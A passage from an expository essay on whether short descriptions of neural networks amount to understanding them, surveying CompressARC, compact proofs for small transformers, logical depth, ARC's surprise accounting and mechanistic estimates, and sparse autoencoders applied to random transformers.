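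A standard image network trained on the same single puzzles solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. OpenAI's o3, trained on internet-scale data, had already scored 87.5% on a comparable set in 2024, so CompressARC is notable for how little data it needs. ARC Prize, which runs competitions on the benchmark, gave CompressARC third place in its 2025 paper awards.

The idea behind CompressARC is to write the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, including some answer for the missing grid, in the hope that this answer will be right. The program contains a network and two pseudo-random seeds. The first seed produces a latent input z, which the network turns into probabilities for the colour of each pixel. The second seed determines which colours are sampled from these probabilities, and must reproduce all the known grids exactly.

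Both are selected seeds, so their lengths reflect information about the puzzle. If the network gives each of 100 known pixels a 99% chance of the right colour, a random draw gets them all right about 37% of the time, and the second seed needs only about 1.4 bits. If the network gives ten colours equal chances at each pixel, the second seed needs about 332 bits, as many as a list of the pixels' colours. Likewise, the first seed gets longer the more precisely z has to take unusual values.

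Searching for these seeds would take far too long, so Liao and Gu's CompressARC instead calculates how long the seeds would be on average and uses gradient descent to reduce that length. This produces an answer to the puzzle without writing the short program.

The estimate leaves out the network's weights, which would make the program long. At 32 bits each, 76,000 weights take 2.4 million bits, while a plain list of the pixels in eight 30 by 30 grids with ten colours takes about 24,000. The longer derivation that Liao and Gu published online starts with a code that includes the weights, but later drops the term for them. They call the omission "somewhat reckless" and suggest that sharing weights between puzzles could shorten the total.

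CompressARC's architecture, which Liao and Gu engineered heavily for this benchmark, also accounts for some of its success. Reordering the examples, permuting the colours or rotating the grids changes the network's output in the same way, so the network does not have to learn these symmetries. Liao and Gu believe that certain layers provide specific abilities, such as connecting dots with lines. CompressARC fails at puzzles that require counting or moving a copy of a shape to a distant place.

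### What the latent input revealed

Liao and Gu could read part of what the network had learned about some puzzles. The input z consists of 18 tables, each organised by a different combination of example, colour, direction, row and column. Because the penalty applies to each table separately, training empties the tables that aren't needed for the puzzle, and the rest show what kind of information the network uses.

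In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre. After training, only four tables still contained information. Two recorded the rows and columns of the dividing lines, and a third matched colours to directions. A person explaining the rule would also mention these parts.

The latent vectors of networks trained in random subspaces were unreadable because a random seed had determined their axes. Here the designers had labelled the axes in advance with the things puzzles are about, and the penalty then showed which axes mattered. Shortness made z easier to read only because the code was already in terms people understood.

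The same pressure can remove information that the network needs. In some repeats of the experiment with the boxes, one of the four tables also emptied, and the network typically failed to recover the correct answer. Liao and Gu describe the run they analysed as lucky.

In another puzzle, the solver has to fill in the smallest rectangle around a red shape. Three tables kept their information, and two of them recorded roughly how many pixels needed filling in each row and column. Liao and Gu write that it is unclear how the network finds the rectangle's edges. A fourth table, which had probably marked the individual pixels, lost most of its content during training, but the answer stayed the same. Liao and Gu believe the network's weights had memorised this information. If so, z became shorter because the information moved into the 76,000 weights, which the penalty did not cover and nobody had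 interpreted.

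## The length of the weights' description and the length of an explanation

An explanation of a system's behaviour can be much longer than a specification of the system. The Game of Life, which has no weights and no training, is a simple example.

### Short rules and long explanations

The Game of Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on ways to explain what trained models do. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* puts the length of these rules at perhaps 200 bits.

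Someone who watches boards that start from random cells will notice regularities, for example that activity in one place may tend to follow activity some distance away along a diagonal. Part of the explanation is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Gliders do not appear in the rules, so a person who has only the rules must discover the pattern and follow it through four steps to see that it moves.

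Gliders are small, but ARC points out that some correlation might have no explanation except the behaviour of a particular pattern of 250 cells. Recording which of those cells are alive takes up to 250 bits, more than the rules take, and patterns can be arbitrarily large. The phrase "the smallest pattern that accounts for this correlation" is a shorter specification, because a program could use it to search for the pattern. But it only specifies which explanation to find, and anyone who wants to use the explanation needs the pattern itself.

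The example is a problem for ARC's hope that explanations are never larger than models. ARC wants programs to search for explanations while a model is training, which would be easier with that limit on their size. Under that limit, an explanation of why GPT-3 associates "happy" with "smile" could contain up to 175 billion numbers. No person could read that, but ARC is looking for explanations that a program can use, which is a weaker requirement than identifying the parts and steps of an interpretable computation.

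ARC proposes limiting the computation used to find an explanation instead of the explanation's length. Gliders can cause a noticeable correlation only if they often form by chance, which takes a large board. A random block of 5 by 5 cells has one chance in 2²⁵, or about 34 million, of containing a given glider with dead cells around it. Many gliders form later from other patterns, but they too need enough cells and steps. A search that spends as much computation on random cells as the simulation does should therefore find gliders about as quickly. ARC conjectures that, in general, finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. It had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample, and it considered this step a likely candidate for the main technical risk in its plan.

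A seed and its generator determine everything the network will do, but if some pattern explains the network's behaviour, a person has to look for it in the running network.

### The length of a program trace

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq says it is too early to worry about how long explanations should be. He compares his understanding of how GPT-4 can talk to a seventeenth-century scholar's understanding of a moving Toyota Corolla. The scholar would need to learn how combustion engines work before a full blueprint was useful. Bushnaq would like a similar basic understanding of language models, ideally a sketch of a program that can talk and that he could write himself.

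One objection is that he is thinking of the wrong length. A member of the team whose work Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) report in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* replied that the thing to compress is the program trace, a record of every step the network takes on every input in its training data, and that the list of weights is only the source code. Jason Gross, who led the project, described a similar baseline in an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, in which anyone can establish how well a network does by writing out all its arithmetic on all the inputs. In his account, an explanation is useful to the extent that it makes most of this unnecessary.

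Traces are far longer than weights. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token. A trace of Pythia-1B running on the 300 billion tokens of its training text would therefore have about 600 billion steps per weight, or about 6 × 10²⁰ in total.

A short description of the weights does not shorten the trace, which is the record of every operation the network performs. If a seed generates a fully connected network with a million weights, running the network on 10,000 pictures still takes about 20 billion operations, and generating the weights adds a few million more.

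The trace does have a short description, since a simple program can print it from the weights and the inputs. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to explain. Gross avoids this problem by counting the time it takes to check a proof, or the proof's length in a system that spells out every step. (Surprise accounting, another way to score explanations, counts bits of surprise.)

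### Proofs about a small network

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and 8,320 weights, which take up about 33 KB. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (nearly 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The researchers then proved lower bounds on accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a percentage from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that every network's accuracy is at least the percentage calculated for it. The argument is short, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in a run of the program. *Evaluating Explanations* presents these proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. An accurate explanation should give a percentage close to the true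 accuracy, and a simple one should take few operations.

Running the network on every input requires no understanding of how it works, but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. If the program checks only half the inputs, the highest accuracy it can guarantee is 50%. Each extra number in the list would multiply the number of operations by more than 64.

To do better, Gross and colleagues had to work out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies the numbers it attends to. With the input 5, 9, 12, 10, the 12 gets about 90% of the attention, so the network outputs 12.

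The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, when the largest number is 12 and the last is 10, a network that is right on 5, 5, 12, 10 and on 9, 9, 12, 10 must also be right on 5, 9, 12, 10, apart from small effects of position. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, taking the worst case over their order. It takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than before, and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

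Shorter proofs cannot check even every combination of three numbers. They rely on the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size and hardly on the last number in the list. The program can then group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case for the group.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
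| Check up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Group the small numbers, with averaging | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Group the small numbers, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The averaging step shows how a little understanding can improve a guarantee. Suppose one part of a network contributes 0 when y is 1 and 10 when y is 2, while another contributes 10 and 0. The total is always 10. A program that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it pairs two different values of y. If someone knows that the second part depends mostly on y, the program can add that part's average for each y to the first part before taking the worst case. The averaging step doubled the guarantee with about the same number of operations.

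The last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues' term for the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Running every input requires no assumptions about the network's structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The shortest proofs in the table leave about 8,000, which is 130,000 times fewer. But this is nearly the same as the number of weights, so someone who compared the explanation with the list of weights would conclude that it had achieved almost nothing.

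Across 102 proof strategies, those that used more understanding of the networks tended to be shorter, and the shorter ones gave weaker guarantees. The link between understanding and length arises partly because Gross and colleagues designed the shorter proofs around their own simple account of the networks. Comparing networks gives more independent evidence. Proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees for networks whose attention fitted that account more closely. For the strategy with the clearest trend, this fit explained 41% of the variation in the guarantees. Gross and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

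The guarantees weaken because a proof must assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. The weights contain small irregularities that do little harm in practice, but a proof that skips the full multiplication must allow for their effects all adding up. When the researchers approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the possible error grew so large that the guarantee became useless. They suspect that such errors often fail to build up for no short, readable reason. They also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

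A seed for the 8,320 weights would not have shortened any of these proofs, because the program would have to generate the weights before it could calculate anything.

Gross counts the time to check a proof but not the time to find it. A proof may therefore cite something long that took great effort to find, such as a 250-cell pattern in the Game of Life, if it makes checking faster. A selected seed also takes effort to find, but it does not make checking faster, because someone still has to generate the Frostbite network and run the game to confirm that it plays well.

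### How long a short description takes to run

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest and nearly shortest programs that produce an object. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be.

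A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, since their shortest program is almost certainly little more than a list of the results. A deep object has a short description that takes a long time to carry out, and no fast description that is nearly as short. Bennett regards the shortest program as the most plausible account of an object's origin, so he treats depth as evidence of a long history.

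Weights generated from a seed are shallow, because a 2 KB script and a seed can produce a million of them in under a second, and a slower program could save at most those 2 KB. Selecting the seed through a search makes little difference to their depth. The search that found the Frostbite network tried many seeds, but 28 bits are enough to record the one it chose. A program that repeated the search could leave out those 28 bits, but it would need a copy of the game, which takes far more space.

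Latent vectors, masks and hypernetworks also produce weights quickly once training has finished, but the numbers that training put into them can be deep. Bennett calls an object deep relative to another if every nearly shortest program that computes it from the other is slow. The weights of Pythia-1B are probably deep relative to its training text. The short program that computes them from this text has to repeat the whole training run, and a fast program would apparently have to contain most of the weights. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort.

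Trained masks can be deep relative to their training data in the same way, but depth does not mean that anyone can read them. For example, Pensia and colleagues' mask that copies a digit classifier took a long search for random numbers that add up to the classifier's weights. Someone who has the classifier can describe the mask briefly as "the output of that search", so the mask is deep relative to the classifier unless there is a faster way to make the same choices. But the search only matched sums to weights, so it doesn't explain anything about digits.

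Bennett also imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's history with a pseudo-random choice. Living things would then have very low Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as they have now. A biologist in that world would have just as much to explain. Likewise, a network trained from seeded initial weights goes through much the same process as one trained from truly random weights.

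### A perfect chess table

By common estimates, a table of the best move in every chess position would have more than 10⁴⁰ entries. A short program could build the table by working backwards from the endings, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to finish.

Bennett calls the program "ambitious" because it starts a long computation that eventually stops. He calls the table, if it is deep, "wise" because it makes many other hard questions easy, such as which side wins from a given position. An ambitious program contains no evidence that anyone has done the computation. Bennett (1994) similarly distinguishes a system that is capable of complex behaviour from one in which complex behaviour has occurred.

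The length of the program does not determine how much explanation the table needs. Nim has a program of the same kind. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. But Nim also has a simple rule for identifying lost positions. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column contains an even number of 1s, the player about to move loses against perfect play. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 counters give 01, 10 and 11, with two 1s in each column, so whoever moves next loses.

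The reason fits in two sentences. Any move from such a position leaves some column with an odd number of 1s, and the opponent can always reply by making every column even again. Since the heaps keep shrinking, the opponent takes the last counter by always replying this way.

This argument covers every Nim position, however large the heaps are. Nobody knows a comparable rule for chess. If someone found one that was quick to apply, the chess table would turn out to be shallow and easy to explain, even though the program that works backwards would be no shorter.

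Parts of the chess table already have short explanations. A player with a king and rook against a lone king can win by driving the lone king to the edge of the board and checkmating it there, using a method that beginners learn. The method explains why nearly all of these positions are wins, even if it doesn't always lead to the fastest win.

### Computations with no shortcut

In his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram suggests that trained networks generally have no equivalent of the rule for Nim. He argues that they rely on computationally irreducible processes, whose results nobody can work out much faster than by running every step. One can trace what such a network does and see that it works, but there is no general account of why.

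Wolfram based this on simplified networks that he could draw. In one of them, each cell in a grid follows one of two fixed rules, and a pattern spreads through the grid from a single cell. Training changes the rule for one cell at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. The goal was a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps. Training easily found such patterns, but most were complicated and just happened to last that long. Wolfram could build a simple solution by hand, using the second rule in one well-chosen place, but training normally missed it. He compares training to building a wall out of whatever stones are lying around. He also believes that networks would lose much of their power if they had to be understandable.

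Wolfram judged mainly from pictures, and a complicated picture doesn't prove that there is no shortcut. The networks that pick the largest of four numbers are a small-scale counterexample. Gross and colleagues trained them in the usual way, yet proved that they were at least 95.3% accurate using four million times less computation than running them on every input would take. The irregularities that weakened their shorter proofs fit Wolfram's view better, because the researchers found no way to show with little computation that these were harmless.

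Wolfram allows for what he calls pockets of computational reducibility. A gas, for example, follows simple laws even though nobody can calculate the path of every molecule. He is unsure whether the pockets in neural networks will have anything to do with the information processing that people want to understand.

One reply is that people rarely need to explain everything a network does. ARC gives the example of a model that predicts what a camera will show. If the model predicts a smiling face, someone may want to know whether it predicts that a person will be in front of the camera or that somebody will tamper with the camera. An explanation only has to be specific enough to distinguish these two possibilities. In the simplest case, it would identify one unit that is active when the model predicts that a person will be there, though ARC thinks real models will be more complicated.

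A comment under Bushnaq's post gives a different kind of partial explanation, for a one-layer language model with 21 million weights that writes children's stories. According to the comment, the model mostly uses statistics about pairs and triples of neighbouring words, along with slightly more complicated variants. In a sample that another commenter posted, a girl sets out for a walk and is soon flying through the sky. If the account is right, it explains why the phrases are fluent but the plot makes no sense, without going through the weights one by one.

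Other commenters doubted that this approach would go far enough for GPT-4. One argued that explaining how GPT-4 talks may require very accurate explanations of arbitrary parts of the model. This doubt applies less to narrow questions, which a single experiment can sometimes settle. Gross and colleagues tested whether the order of the four numbers affects which ones the networks attend to by setting the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero. Average accuracy was 99.93%, compared with 99.92% before, so the networks can do the task without that part.

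## Whether a random network is already understood

An arbitrary seed is a counterexample to the link between short descriptions and understanding only if there is something in its network to understand. One objection is that a random network may have no structure beyond the distribution its weights were drawn from, so "these weights are random" may be the whole explanation. Someone with the seed and the generator's code would then have a short description and also know everything worth knowing about the computation.

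Even if this objection is right, it doesn't depend on the seed being short, because the same explanation covers a network whose weights were set by real coin tosses. But it would still make seeded networks poor examples of computations that nobody understands. Judging the objection requires a standard for when an explanation is complete, and ARC has proposed one.

### Assuming no structure by default

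It is hard to prove that something lacks structure. Mathematicians widely believe that zeros make up a tenth of the digits of π, for example, but nobody has proved it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that there is no structure until someone points some out, and then revising the best guess to account for it. The best guess for the share of zeros in π is therefore 1/10. Unlike a correct proof, this guess might have to change if someone found a pattern in the digits.

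ARC estimated the accuracy of a network that picks the largest of four numbers. It approximated the effects of the small irregularities in the weights instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

ARC now calls such a result a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of a network's behaviour deduced from its structure rather than from running it on samples. A very crude example is that a network choosing between ten answers will be right 10% of the time, which is roughly accurate for a classifier with random weights.

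### Counting surprise

ARC scores explanations by surprise accounting, which uses the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the bits for everything in the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into two halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the results. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

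| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND gate in one half also matches an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as the result of a coin toss, which is one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the OR gate reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Working out the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more observations and barely lowers the total. But seven more observations show that one half computes the exact opposite of the other. For any input, one of the halves outputs TRUE, so the OR gate always does too.

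ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the optimisation that produced the behaviour. If one in 2ˢ candidates would have done as well, selecting one takes s bits of optimisation. For the circuit, ARC chose one half at random and made the other half its negation. This took 23 binary choices, which set seven gates, 15 places where a NOT gate could go and the final gate. So there is no reason to expect a better explanation than the one with 23 bits of surprise. ARC's *AlgZoo* likewise defines full understanding of a network as a mechanistic estimate with no more bits of surprise than the bits of optimisation used to select the network.

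Nobody selected an arbitrary seed for its network's performance, so choosing it involved zero bits of optimisation. If the network's accuracy is at chance level, "the weights are random" predicts that accuracy with no surprise. By ARC's test, this fully explains the network's accuracy, and the objection is correct to that extent.

However, the test applies to one property at a time. The network from the toy generator's seed 7 ignores x whenever both inputs are positive, while the one from seed 8 does not. Both networks' weights come from the same distribution, so the distribution cannot explain the difference. A person can find the explanation only by looking at the particular weights.

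### A seed chosen to fit 20 labels

The network selected to match 20 coin-toss labels can illustrate how ARC's test works for selected seeds, although ARC does not discuss this case. The search covered about 2²⁰ seeds, so it applied about 20 bits of optimisation. Running the network on the 20 pictures and checking each label accounts for the perfect score. Each check could have gone either way, so it adds 1 bit of surprise, and no surprise remains after all 20 checks. The total of 20 bits equals the optimisation, so by this test the fit is fully accounted for, although nobody has found an algorithm in the network.

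This seems the right verdict, because there was no rule behind the labels for the network to follow.

But the account can't be used to predict whether the network will output 0 or 1 for a new, twenty-first picture, or whether brightening that picture would change the answer. The weights determine both, possibly for a simple reason, such as a unit that responds to overall brightness. To predict the network's answers, someone still has to look for such reasons or run the network.

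The test gives a different result when the task has a rule. In an earlier example, one random network in 1,000 followed a simple rule closely enough to label 100 pictures correctly. Selecting that network takes about 10 bits and checking the labels one by one takes 100 bits, which leaves 90 bits to explain. Someone could try to find the rule in the network's units. They could also deduce from the architecture that one random network in 1,000 follows the rule, which would reduce the total to about 10 bits but again would not show how this particular network follows it.

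The network that plays Frostbite was found by searching over 28-bit seeds, so the search cannot have applied more than 28 bits of optimisation. A full explanation of the network's high scores may therefore contain at most 28 bits of surprise, and a move-by-move account of the recorded games would soon exceed that. The short seed sets this limit but does not help us find the explanation.

### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

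ARC published the AlgZoo networks as test cases for full understanding. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and ARC trained them on simple tasks. The networks it has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. It has 10 weights and two hidden units, and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. ARC built an ideal version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. After this version reads x and then y, one unit contains y − x and the other x − y, with negative values replaced by zero. The network that measures the distance between two numbers uses the same quantities, but its output adds them instead of comparing them. For 5 followed by 3, the units in the ideal version contain 0 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second number.

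The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. ARC rescales the units, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The difference between the network's scores for the two positions is then a₀x − a₁y, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four regions, the network is right as long as the larger of a₀ and a₁ is the correct one for that region. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal.

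| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation leaves almost no surprise, because it predicts an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000. Measuring the error rate that precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming full understanding. The 40-bit figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the only firm limit is 320 bits, the size of the weights at 32 bits each.

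Checking every region works only for tiny networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for deeper networks the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for a network with 32 weights that takes three numbers as input. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure.

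The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. At 32 bits per weight, its exact description is about 1.7 KB long. That is shorter than the 2,060-byte description of a digit classifier as a seed and a latent vector, but ARC does not fully understand the 432-weight network.

ARC worked out what some of the 16 hidden units do. One approximately stores the largest number read before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. Three more approximately compute the maximum with or without one particular recent number, minus the latest number. Maxima that leave out one number are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units in the trained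 network have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to those in its own network. ARC also has no good way to handle the errors from its approximations, so it cannot derive the 95.3% from the weights.

Readers made some progress on the problem in an online discussion. One found that four units closely track a combination of the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another, Keane, sorted the units into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and later described the hidden state as following a spiral, with an angle that the output weights convert into a position. Another participant asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded with a more detailed analysis of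 which units are active at each step, but did not estimate the accuracy. ARC's open challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does. ARC would consider this a major breakthrough, though easier than fully understanding the network.

### Estimates for particular random networks

ARC has had more success with random networks that are hundreds of times larger. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with up to 256 units per layer. The task is to estimate the average of each output over normally distributed random inputs, given the weights of one particular network.

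Someone who knows only that a network's weights are random has to guess that its average outputs are zero, because positive and negative weights are equally likely. But the averages in any one network generally aren't zero. With ReLU activations and one wide middle layer, they account for about a third of the outputs' mean square. Knowing that the weights are random therefore doesn't fully explain even this simple property.

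Wu and colleagues' method passes a summary of the activations through the network, layer by layer, without running any inputs:

1. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs.
2. At each layer, it uses the weights to calculate the means of the units, how pairs of units vary together and, in more expensive versions, similar quantities for groups of three or four.
3. It approximates the effect of the activation function on these quantities and ignores finer detail.
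4. At the last layer, it reads off the means of the outputs.

According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the general approach dates from 2022, but new details were essential for making it accurate. For the same amount of computation, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two middle layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of any fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high.

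A network with four middle layers of 256 units has about 330,000 weights in their setup, roughly 760 times as many as the trained network that ARC could not explain. The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to analyse. The two tasks differ, since one concerns average outputs and the other the accuracy of a trained network, but the comparison still supports part of the objection. Random weights make a network easier to describe statistically, because many interactions between units are too small and irregular to matter for the average.

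The method uses only the weights, so a short seed gives it no advantage. It also predicts averages over many inputs, so finding out how the network will respond to one picture still requires running it.

Wu and colleagues do not know how to match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise, and they call trained networks a key challenge. They suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. Finding the structured part would probably require a record of training.

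They conjecture that, given such a record, a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling. The intuition is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. The conjecture would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents a version of this conjecture as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

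### Coincidences that call for a reason

Assuming no structure by default, as ARC does, is safe only if surprising behaviour always has a reason that someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

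The circuits are reversible, which means that different inputs always produce different outputs. Inputs and outputs are both strings of 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has one chance in 1,024 of doing the same. If outputs were random, there would be about 1,000 matches on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has no matches, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

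The conjecture is that a single fast program can check the reasons for all such coincidences. The program receives a circuit and a hint of moderate length:

- For every circuit with no matches, some hint makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

The hint can describe structure, such as "this circuit flips every bit". It doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may wrongly accept some circuits with matches. If the second condition had to hold for every circuit with a match, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim about efficient proofs that most computer scientists doubt.

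The 20 coin-toss labels are a much smaller coincidence, and a person can check them one by one. But the number of inputs to the circuit grows exponentially with n, so the program cannot check them all. A seed that generates the circuit would not be a useful hint by itself, since the program already has the circuit.

ARC wants to know whether a trained network's good performance, which would be an outrageous coincidence in a random network, always has a reason that a program can use. ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable in this sense if the conjecture proved false.

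Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. A coincidence is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. One can test this by fixing two inputs, drawing many random networks and checking whether the two outputs are correlated. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that, for very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, this correlation fades with depth if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero over normally distributed inputs.

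The S-shaped tanh function meets both conditions, but ReLU does not because its outputs are never negative and average about 0.4. For ReLU, the formula turns a correlation of 0 into 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, eventually approaching 1. If the average is subtracted from ReLU's outputs, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, eventually approaching 0.

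If a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output for very different inputs, the distribution of its weights is enough to explain why. The same behaviour in a deep tanh network would be surprising, and the explanation would have to involve its particular weights. The ReLU case fits Teney and colleagues' finding that random ReLU networks favour simple functions.

Dunbar and Aaronson's proof relies on an approximation for wide networks, and the required width generally grows exponentially with depth. They also state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, without taking a view on whether it is true. In this version, the coincidence is that no input of 1s and −1s makes every output negative. As stated, this does not seem rare enough. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so on average one of them does.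 If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such input, which conflicts with the requirement that the program reject 99% of random networks. Using fewer outputs than inputs would make the coincidence rarer.

### Readable features in random transformers

Anyone who objects that random networks contain nothing to find must also explain why a popular interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder, finds plenty in them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite the activations of a larger one as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers call these items features and hope that each corresponds to a concept. Because there can be tens of thousands of features, a language model usually writes a description of each one after seeing the text in which it is most active.

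Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such descriptions show that a network has learned anything. (The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it under that name.) They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, in five versions:

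- the trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance in each matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token appeared.

Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. They gave a language model each description along with texts in which some tokens were marked, and the model had to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

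For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The paper gives individual scores for 16 trained features, which range from 0.63 to 0.99. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier result by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

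In the random models, most features responded to a single token, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had high scores. One that was active on the first parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, scored 0.90. Heap and colleagues measured how evenly a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased through the layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random ones.

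The written descriptions can hide this difference. In a model with entirely random weights, the texts that most activated one feature contained "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but the language model writing the descriptions described the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

One could object that the tool described the random models correctly. A random network that receives the same embedding for "small" every time tends to produce recognisable activations for it, so a feature that detects "small" does exist. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and show in simplified examples that random layers preserve sparse patterns in their inputs and may even sharpen them. On this view, the features show that the computation keeps different words apart, which is a true but modest finding. The control supports this, since the scores collapsed when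 words no longer had consistent embeddings.

The experiments covered one family of models and relied mainly on one language model to write and judge the descriptions. In a study on chess, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that the tool has found more in a trained model than it would in a random one.

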